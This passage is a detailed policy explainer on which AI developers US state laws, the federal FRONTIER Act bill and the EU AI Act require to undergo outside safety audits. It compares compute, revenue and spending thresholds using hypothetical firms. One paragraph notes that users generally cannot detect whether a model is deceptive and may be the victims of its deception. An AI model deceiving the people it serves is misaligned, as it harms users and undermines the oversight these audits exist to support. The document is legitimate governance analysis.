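# Which AI Developers Safety Audits Cover, by Size of Firm

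## What a safety audit is and how a rule decides who needs one

In an AI safety audit, an outside party with access to non-public information examines whether an AI developer's models and practices meet a stated standard. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require such audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Skadden. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, describes how legislators in New York and California had earlier put mandatory outside checks into their own bills and then removed them. Any law of this kind has to define which firms it covers, which is difficult partly because one AI model often passes through several firms before it reaches the people it affects.

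### From developer to deployer

Suppose a large laboratory trains a general-purpose language model. A software company trains the model further on medical records so it can draft discharge notes, and a hospital gives the tool to its doctors. The laboratory is the developer, the software company is a fine-tuner (a "downstream modifier" in EU documents), and the hospital is a deployer.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer chooses the data, runs the training and can inspect the model's internals, as well as the failed experiments and safety tests that it never published. It also controls most of the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of part of the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, lists safeguards such as filtering the training data, training the model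 to refuse certain requests, screening inputs and outputs, and limiting early access to vetted users. The developer knows much less about what happens when others, such as a hospital, use the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, notes that developers may lack information about downstream effects. This gap is widest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

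The software company can change how the model behaves, including by weakening the refusals the laboratory trained into it. If the model is open-weight, the company has a full copy and can run it on its own machines, beyond the reach of the laboratory's screening. If the model is closed, the company typically sends its training examples to the laboratory's servers and gets back a customised version that it can query but cannot inspect. In both cases, the company learns about the original training and testing mainly from what the laboratory provides. Developers who sign the EU code commit to giving documentation to firms that build on their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, though many free and open-source models are exempt.

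The hospital decides what the tool is for, which records it can reach and whether a doctor checks each note. It is also the firm best placed to notice a wrong note, but it has little chance of finding a flaw introduced in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that users generally cannot detect whether a model is deceptive, and may be the victims of its deception.

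These roles overlap in practice. Developers often deploy their own models, and a fine-tuner that adds enough capability resembles a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any firm as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, whether by more training or by adding features such as the use of software tools. "Significantly" is a matter of judgement, and a law that treats the two roles differently has to define the boundary between them.

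### What separates an audit from other checks

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of check. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as find exploitable flaws in software or help someone make a biological weapon. Outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, run these tests. An auditor may use the results, but they don't show whether the firm guards the model's weights against theft or whether anyone there has the authority to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures a property, from verification, which confirms a particular claim. An audit in their sense does both and compares the findings with a standard.

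An internal audit covers much of the same material as a safety audit, but for a different reader. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a management function that reports to the company's own board and by design has unrestricted access to internal information. A firm can hire outsiders to do this work, so using an outside contractor does not by itself make an internal audit a safety audit. The distinction depends on whether the auditors answer to the company or can give people outside it an independent conclusion.

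A certificate attests that a firm, a product or a management system meets a published standard. Anthropic, for example, holds one for ISO 27001, an information security standard. This is useful evidence about the firm's information security, but almost no evidence about whether its models would help someone carry out a poisoning.

None of these checks necessarily covers the whole organisation. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with safety frameworks, which set out how developers will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found no standardised external audits of compliance with those frameworks.

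### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a firm did what its framework says, while an adequacy assessment checks whether the framework, if followed, is good enough. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, although they prefer the word "review" for voluntary checks.

Illinois requires a compliance audit. Skadden describes the auditor's task as checking the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the task more narrowly, as checking whether the developer follows its own published framework. Under either description, the auditor does not have to decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

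This matters because the frameworks differ so much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Suppose auditors confirmed that both firms had kept every one of their commitments. Both would pass, and both could truthfully tell customers so, though one had committed itself to far less. (The scores grade documents. A firm may do more than it writes down, or less.)

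A compliance audit can even reward vagueness. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a framework in which a laboratory states that it "may also solicit external expert input". The laboratory cannot break that promise, so an auditor has nothing to check. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve firms used similar wording for decisions as important as pausing development. They also found that some firms had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. A compliance audit would measure such a firm against the weaker text.

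Audits could also assess whether a framework is adequate, but someone would have to define adequacy. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the US federal government to do this by holding every covered developer's framework to minimum standards. Under the EU code, developers should assess both "Framework adequacy" and "Framework adherence" at least once a year after a model goes on the market, but they assess themselves, so this is not an outside audit. The criteria for judging adequacy are also still poor. Even Stelling and colleagues, who used 65 criteria, mostly recorded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was.

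### What a rule can attach to

A rule can pick out its subjects by the model, by the company or by the use.

Model-based coverage depends on a property of the model. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), a total also called training compute. Company-based coverage depends on the firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach for the most advanced AI, offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent over $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Use-based coverage depends on what the system does for people. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments where AI made decisions that materially affected someone's access to such things as work, credit and health care.

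In the hospital example, a compute rule would cover the laboratory if its model was large enough. It might also cover the software company, depending on how the law treats modified models. A spending rule would cover the laboratory and almost certainly nobody else. A use rule could cover all three firms, even if the underlying model were small and cheap.

The duties a rule imposes can be broader than the condition that brings a firm under it. A law can apply to firms with a large model and then require an audit of the whole company, including its security and staff vetting. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend considering the whole company when setting duties, whatever the trigger, because a firm that lets a foreign government steal its training methods has created a danger that no test of its own models would reveal. A rule can also combine conditions. CSIS notes that US bills often pair a compute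 threshold with a test of cost or revenue.

### The measures behind a threshold

Most of these rules need a numerical threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and places heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. The report suggests judging each quantity by when it becomes available, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The table applies roughly those tests to six quantities.

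| Measure | When the figure exists | Who can check it | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | The developer; operators of the computing facilities | The model's capability, and through it the danger |
| Revenue | At the end of the accounting year | Accountants and tax authorities | Ability to bear the cost; loosely, commercial reach |
| Development spending | In the budget, then in the accounts | Accountants, once the law defines what counts | Closeness to the frontier |
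| Number of users | After release | The developer or hosting service; often nobody for open-weight models | How many people a failure could reach |
| Capability | During or after training | Anyone with enough access and an accepted test | Almost nothing: it is close to the danger itself |
| Field of use | When a deployer picks a task | The deployer and the regulator of that field | What a mistake would cost the person affected |

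Rules usually use training compute to decide which developers need an audit, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and so know early whether the rule will apply. A compute threshold also spares smaller developers, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* observes. Its weakness is that it assumes more capable models take more compute to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) traces this assumption to a period when developers made models more capable mainly by making the initial training run bigger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to work through a problem before answering, and it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition of a covered model.

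Compute is also hard to count. Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote, so lawmakers must decide whether to count the compute that produced the text. They must also decide how to count a run that crashed and had to restart. Two states may decide differently, and a firm near the threshold has good reason to prefer the method that exempts it. The California report recommends keeping compute as an easy first filter, but not as the only test.

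Revenue is much easier to establish but much less closely related to the danger. A bank that is trying out chatbots has enormous revenue, while the Chinese company DeepSeek built highly influential models though it was comparatively small. The California report uses DeepSeek to argue against generic measures of company size. Spending on AI development is a better guide to which firms are at the frontier, but only if the law can define which spending counts, and firms may record the same work in different ways.

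A regulator can use the number of users to estimate how far a failure would spread. The EU already uses this measure for online platforms, which face heavier duties from 45 million monthly users. But users can be counted only after a model's release, which is too late for any duty that governs how the firm trains it. For an open-weight model, the companies that host it may know more about how many people use it than the developer does.

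Capability seems to be the measure everyone would prefer, and Brundage and colleagues use it to define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. But capability is hard to write into law, partly because experts still disagree about which tests of danger to trust. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress another problem, which is that a firm has a motive not to run a test if a bad result would bring it under the law. A relative definition such as Brundage and colleagues' avoids some of these problems, but they concede that it can miss a specialised model with poor general scores and one dangerous skill.

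A rule based on field of use lists the fields it covers, such as hiring, lending and medicine, and needs no numerical threshold. But it can be unclear which uses fall within those fields. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under HB 1709, a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. They are critics of the bill and may be reading it at its broadest, but its wording allowed that reading.

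Nobody can enforce or obey a rule without a way to tell what it covers, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out. Letting firms decide whether a rule covers them is risky. The California report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that did this, and researchers found widespread "null compliance".

### Two kinds of error

Risk rises gradually, but a threshold is a single cutoff, so it will misclassify some firms. Brundage and colleagues use "false positives" for audits that are unduly burdensome given a firm's real risk, and "false negatives" for dangerous firms that receive too little scrutiny or none. Read strictly, the second term includes a dangerous firm that undergoes a compliance audit but passes because the framework is too weak to catch the problem.

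The same threshold can become too broad over time. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. When the code was published, they warned that the Act's compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. A small model like o1-mini could still fall below the threshold.

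Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, since a lower threshold covers more dangerous firms and also more harmless ones. To reduce both, a regulator needs a better measure or the power to look at individual cases. Brundage and colleagues raise the possibility of technically skilled officials who can grant exemptions quickly. The two errors also affect different people. A start-up that has to pay for a needless audit knows it immediately and can complain to its legislator, whereas the people whom an unaudited model will harm do not yet know that they will be harmed. Whether a rule should stop at the largest developers therefore depends on how much danger developers below the threshold pose and how much it would cost to look for it.

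## Which large developers the law requires to be audited

The Illinois audit law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, and its first audits are due a year later. California and New York regulate the same developers but don't require audits. A bill in Congress would require audits nationally, while the EU relies on a voluntary code under which outsiders test models. All of these rules use training compute as the first test of which developers they cover. The American ones add a financial test, and most of the differences in who needs an auditor come from how legislators wrote it.

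### California drops its audits

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models that exceeded its compute threshold and cost over $100 million to train. Developers of such models would have had to hire a third-party auditor to assess their compliance, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that came next. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards.

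That audit would probably have gone further than the one Illinois now requires. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to take reasonable measures against critical harm. To check compliance, an auditor would have had to judge whether those measures were reasonable, which is most of what an adequacy assessment involves. The bill also had no revenue test, so even a developer with no revenue would have needed an auditor once it had trained an expensive enough model. One of Newsom's objections was that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

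Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53, a much narrower bill about transparency, in 2025. Its earlier versions still required independent audits, starting in 2030, and set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million. By September 2025, legislators had removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded every model below the compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the changes to "opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three more opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, supported it. Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026.

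SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Revenue from any source counts, so a laboratory inside a search or retail company can meet the threshold through its parent's sales even if its own models earn nothing.

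Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller frontier developers publish a much less detailed report, covering things such as the release date, the languages a model supports and its intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents, but they don't need a framework, so a compliance auditor would have nothing to check their conduct against.

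The only provisions on outside scrutiny that remain in SB 53 are disclosure requirements. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and each release report must state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

### New York follows California, and Illinois does not

New York's RAISE Act lost its outside checks in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 defined large developers by their spending on computing power. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the Act close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 for compute and $500 million for revenue. It takes effect in January 2027.

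Illinois's SB 315 adopts the same definitions and restores the audit requirement. Large frontier developers must write, publish and update a safety framework, much as in California, and have an independent third party audit them every year. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for how developers report, keep and publish the results, according to *IL SB0315*, LegiScan's record of the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the three state laws as one emerging framework. It finds that a later federal draft, which has its own $500 million threshold, largely shares their definition of a large frontier developer.

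The audit clause does not seem to have lost the bill many votes. The Illinois Senate passed it by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Senators filed the first floor amendment on May 11, 2026, and the bill cleared both chambers on May 29. California legislators had earlier dropped an audit requirement that would not have taken effect for more than four years. By the time Illinois acted, California already required developers to publish frameworks, which gave auditors a document to check, and the largest developers had been subject to that law for several months. These changes made an audit requirement a smaller step than it had been in 2025, though they may not be why Illinois succeeded.

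Developers have a year after the law takes effect to put a framework into practice before the first audits. Congress could also override the law during that year.

### The federal bill and its three tiers

In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its only financial threshold for audits was $500 million in annual revenue. Developers above it would have needed two audits a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government to assess AI developers, would have done the audits. According to *US Federal*, a summary of the draft by the law firm DLA Piper, an IVO would have checked compliance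 and assessed whether the framework was adequate.

Even the basic tier in the draft had a revenue test, so a laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could train a frontier model and have no obligations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion, according to the post.

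Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's safety rules on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report safety incidents, but it needs no auditor.
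- A **large frontier developer** has also, over the preceding 36 months, had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and retain an independent auditor every year to check that it complies.
- A **very large frontier developer** has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an IVO to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

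The duties accumulate, so a very large developer needs both the compliance audit and the IVO's assessment.

The federal revenue figures are three-year totals, whereas California's $500 million is for one year. A firm that earned $500 million a year would take in $1.5 billion over three years, thirty times the federal threshold for a large developer. So for most firms that qualify as large, the $1 billion of spending will be the deciding condition.

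The bill defines that spending broadly. It includes money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the firm records it in its accounts. One difficulty remains, since a firm may train models and serve customers in the same data centre. Serving customers is not on the list, so someone would have to divide the bill. (The definition of an affiliate has a gap of its own. Read literally, it covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which would leave out a laboratory that its parent owns directly. That looks like a drafting slip.)

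The compliance auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The auditor must have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

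The bill also directs a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, to stop firms from passing the audit by promising little. If those requirements were specific, the yearly audit would measure a firm against standards it had not written itself.

The IVO has the harder task of judging whether a very large developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A more useful model may therefore pass even if it is more dangerous. Engineers can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but there is no accepted method for weighing, for example, a model's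 contribution to medicine against a small chance of mass death.

The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Its work would also cover unreleased models that a firm uses internally. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an IVO that concluded a catastrophe was imminent would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out an imbalance, since the Secretary could suspend any frontier developer's model but only the auditors of top-tier developers would have to report an imminent catastrophe.

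Compared with the June draft, the FRONTIER Act extends yearly compliance audits to firms with far less revenue but limits adequacy assessments to the very largest developers. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue and $6 billion in AI spending over three years would have faced an adequacy assessment under the draft but would face only a compliance audit under the bill.

### Where the bill stands

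The FRONTIER Act is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought Congress might combine the bill with related ones for a floor vote in December.

The midterm elections then changed who would write the next version. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated bill. The main reported change is that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*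 (2026). The July text would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, and Trahan's office had named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. By the end of November Trahan had not released the full text of the new version, so its tiers could still differ from those above.

The present bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a competing bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry.

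In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a federal accord with Trump that firms can leave without breaking the law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as focused largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

### The European tier

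The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold one-tenth as high as the American laws do. By default it treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing "systemic risk" and places extra duties on the developer, whatever its revenue. According to the California committee's analysis, regulators can also consider a model's measured capabilities, its estimated training cost or its reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

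The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but it does not generally require them to hire an outside auditor. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it has reason to. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators routinely test their models for systemic risks, though they still assess their own frameworks.

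There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also go ahead without evaluators if it searched early and could not find qualified ones, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. The second exception could matter a lot while there are few evaluators to hire.

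Even a ten-person company is in the systemic-risk tier if it has a model above 10^25 operations. But under the Code, small and medium-sized companies can comply in simpler ways, and those that struggle to arrange an external evaluation can ask the EU's AI Office for help.

### Four invented firms

The table applies the rules to four hypothetical developers. The first three have each trained a model with 2×10^26 operations. Spending and revenue cover 36 months unless the table gives a yearly figure. The table omits New York because its Act, like California's, doesn't require any of the four to be audited.

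| Firm | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Giant:** $30 billion revenue a year, $40 billion AI spending | Large tier; no audit | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Very large tier: yearly compliance audit and IVO assessment | Systemic-risk tier; external evaluation if it signs the Code |
| **Lab without sales:** no revenue, $3 billion AI spending | Basic tier; no audit | No audit | Basic tier; no audit | As for the giant, once it releases a model in the EU |
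| **Lab with some sales:** $80 million revenue, $1.2 billion AI spending | Basic tier; no audit | No audit | Large tier: yearly compliance audit | As for the giant |
| **Rich firm, small model:** $20 billion revenue a year, 3×10^24 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Below the systemic-risk line, unless regulators designate the model |

Current American laws require only giant developers to have an auditor. The FRONTIER Act would extend this requirement to labs that have some revenue, though far less than the states' threshold, and have spent enough to be serious developers.

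The lab without sales has spent two and a half times as much, yet it would still escape the audit requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the bill fixes the loophole for such labs. The bill does so for transparency and incident reports, but not for audits, because a developer must pass both financial tests to count as large, and this lab fails the revenue test. The usual argument for a revenue test, that small firms cannot afford an audit, hardly applies to a company that has spent $3 billion. Replacing "both" with "either" would cover the lab, but also any frontier developer with $50 million of sales and a small research budget. A spending test alone would be better because it would cover the lab without adding those developers.

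The lab might fall into the large tier through interest income alone, because the bill's definitions do not specify what counts as gross revenue. If interest counted, $1 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $120 million over three years, more than twice the threshold.

No American rule covers a firm whose model is small, however much the firm earns and whatever the model can do. Only the European rules would let a regulator reach a small, specialised model with a single dangerous skill, and that would require a decision about that particular model.

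A fifth kind of firm would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a software company with $2 billion of revenue a year trains one model above 10^26 operations and spends $600 million on AI over three years. Illinois would require an audit because the company meets both the compute and revenue tests. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion on AI. If Congress enacted the July text, its limits on state law could free the company from the audit that Illinois now requires. Illinois could presumably keep that requirement under the approach in Trahan's November summary.

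### How many real firms this covers

No regulator has published a list of the firms above these thresholds, so any count is an estimate. The top tier is the easiest to estimate. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the very large tier of the FRONTIER Act. Tech Times names Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that the June draft would have covered with its $500 million revenue threshold. Meta is a plausible fifth because it builds its own frontier models and its revenue is far above that threshold.

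Beyond those five, the number of firms covered by the $500 million laws depends on facts that companies often keep private. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the largest Chinese technology groups pass any revenue test, but outsiders can't easily tell whether each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is also unclear how a state would make a Chinese developer with no American office hire an auditor. Five to ten firms seems a reasonable estimate for Illinois, though the number actually audited is more likely to be near the low end.

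Some models have probably passed 10^26 operations of training compute by now. If none had, these laws would cover no developers, whatever their revenue. The California committee's analysis cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use roughly 100 times the training compute of 2023. Outside estimates put the leading models of 2023 at around 10^25 operations, so the projected increase would put their successors well past 10^26. A projection is weaker evidence than a measurement, but this one would have to be too high by roughly a factor of ten for the leading developers to remain below the threshold.

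The large tier of the FRONTIER Act would add developers with modest sales and heavy spending. There cannot be many, because few young companies have $1 billion to spend on AI development in three years, and some of the ones with that much money have no sales. Perhaps ten to fifteen firms in total would need the yearly compliance audit, but this estimate is much less certain than the one for the top tier. The EU's systemic-risk tier is probably about as large or larger, since its lower compute threshold covers more developers as training gets cheaper.

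As training gets cheaper and more firms can afford 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in the American rules will exclude fewer of them, and coverage will almost always depend on revenue and spending. Illinois requires large frontier developers to file disclosure statements and pay a fee, so its officials should start to learn during 2027 which companies consider themselves covered, which would give a better count for at least that state.

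## Rules and certificates that reach fine-tuners and deployers

Most firms that fine-tune or deploy AI are far below the thresholds in the frontier laws, but other rules cover some of them. Whether these rules apply depends on how much a firm changes a model or what it uses the model for, and few require an outside check. When the EU was preparing its AI Act, it expected about 85% of AI systems to face no requirements, according to the European Commission.

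### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) considers this to happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

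Suppose the software company in the hospital example starts from an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 6.3×10^24 operations for this model. The company would become a provider if its own training used more than a third of that, 2.1×10^24 operations. Training the model on 100 million tokens of medical records would use about 4.2×10^19, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider, which is more text than any hospital has in its discharge notes.

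If a fine-tuner does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for an original in the systemic-risk tier and a third of 10^23 for any other. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold would fall from 2.1×10^24 to about 3.3×10^22 operations, which the company would reach by training on roughly 80 billion tokens. Fine-tuners therefore have good reason to find out how much compute the original took.

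The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat two firms differently for the same work. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold and calls it "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

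If the original model is outside the systemic-risk tier, a fine-tuner that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original is in the systemic-risk tier, the fine-tuner takes on all of that tier's duties, including notifying the Commission and assessing the risks. Those duties don't generally include hiring an outside auditor, so even a very heavy modification would not by itself lead to a safety audit.

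The main weakness of the test is that compute measures how much someone trained a model, not what the training changed. Removing a model's refusals can take very little compute, far below the one-third mark, but might well alter the model's systemic risk, which is part of the Commission's underlying test. A report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, discusses measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing what the original and modified models can do or how they answer the same questions. This would track the danger more closely, but someone would have to test each modified model before knowing whether the rules apply to it, which is a lot to ask of a small firm.

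A firm's position can also depend on factors other than how much it trains. If it fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's servers, the developer still controls the weights, which the Commission treats as potentially important in deciding who made the modification. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there becomes the model's provider, and could take on a provider's duties without having trained anything.

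### Two readings of the FRONTIER Act

Suppose a firm of 20 people downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^21. In the EU, the firm would have to use more than 5×10^25 operations to become a provider, so it is far below that threshold. Its status is less clear under the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

The bill's test for whether a firm has trained a frontier model counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (U.S. House of Representatives text). California's SB 53, already in force, has a nearly identical sentence.

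On a broad reading, the 20-person firm is a frontier developer because fine-tuning is a kind of training, and the compute total for the firm's new model includes the original training run. The bill does not say that the same company must have done both the original training and the fine-tuning. The phrase "preceding foundation model" fits another company's model at least as well as one of the firm's own earlier models.

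On a narrow reading, the firm is not a frontier developer because it used only 10^21 operations, far below the threshold of 10^26. The sentence about later modifications would then serve only to stop a laboratory from staying below the threshold by treating the last part of its training as a separate project. The bill's definition of AI spending supports this reading, since it lists "training", "fine-tuning" and "modification" as separate activities. If fine-tuning is different from training, a firm that only fine-tunes has not trained a frontier model.

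In the sponsors' summary, Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the count as covering the original run and any later substantial modification, but does not specify who has to make the modification. Elsewhere, the bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include releasing a model's weights and adding a feature. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for such changes. Those criteria might separate a firm that teaches a model medical vocabulary from one that removes its safeguards, but they would not necessarily determine who counts as having trained the model.

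The drafters seem more likely to have meant the narrow reading, because a bill with a tier for firms that spend $10 billion was probably not written to cover everyone who uploads a customised version of a large open model. But the narrow reading has a problem too, because it allows a frontier model to exist without a frontier developer. Suppose one laboratory trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and releases the weights, and a second company adds 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model has taken 1.1×10^26 operations, but neither company has used 10^26. The table compares the two readings with the EU test.

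| Who modifies what | EU one-third test | FRONTIER Act, broad reading | FRONTIER Act, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software company adds 4.2×10^19 to a model of 6.3×10^24 | Not a provider | Not covered | Not covered |
| 20-person firm adds 10^21 to a model of 1.5×10^26 | Not a provider | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| Well-funded company adds 3×10^25 to a model of 8×10^25 | Provider, with systemic-risk duties | Frontier developer | Not covered |

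On either reading, the 20-person firm would not have to hire an auditor, because it is too small for the tier where audits begin. On the broad reading, it would have to produce a transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. Some of these duties would make little sense for such a firm. For example, it would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, even though the weights it started from are free to download.

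The broad reading has one advantage for safety, because the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power to suspend models covers only frontier developers. Under the narrow reading, that power would not cover a small company that released a version of a very large open model with its safeguards removed. Congress could avoid this problem by using one definition for the firms that owe regular duties and a wider one for the models that the Secretary may suspend.

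### Who assesses high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for AI systems that do sensitive work, such as screening job applicants. These "high-risk" rules apply whatever the size of the underlying model or the firm. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The provider usually does the assessment itself, but sometimes a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated, must do it.

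The table's assessment rules come from the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of that article of the Act. The dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification of people | The provider may do it alone if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
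| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
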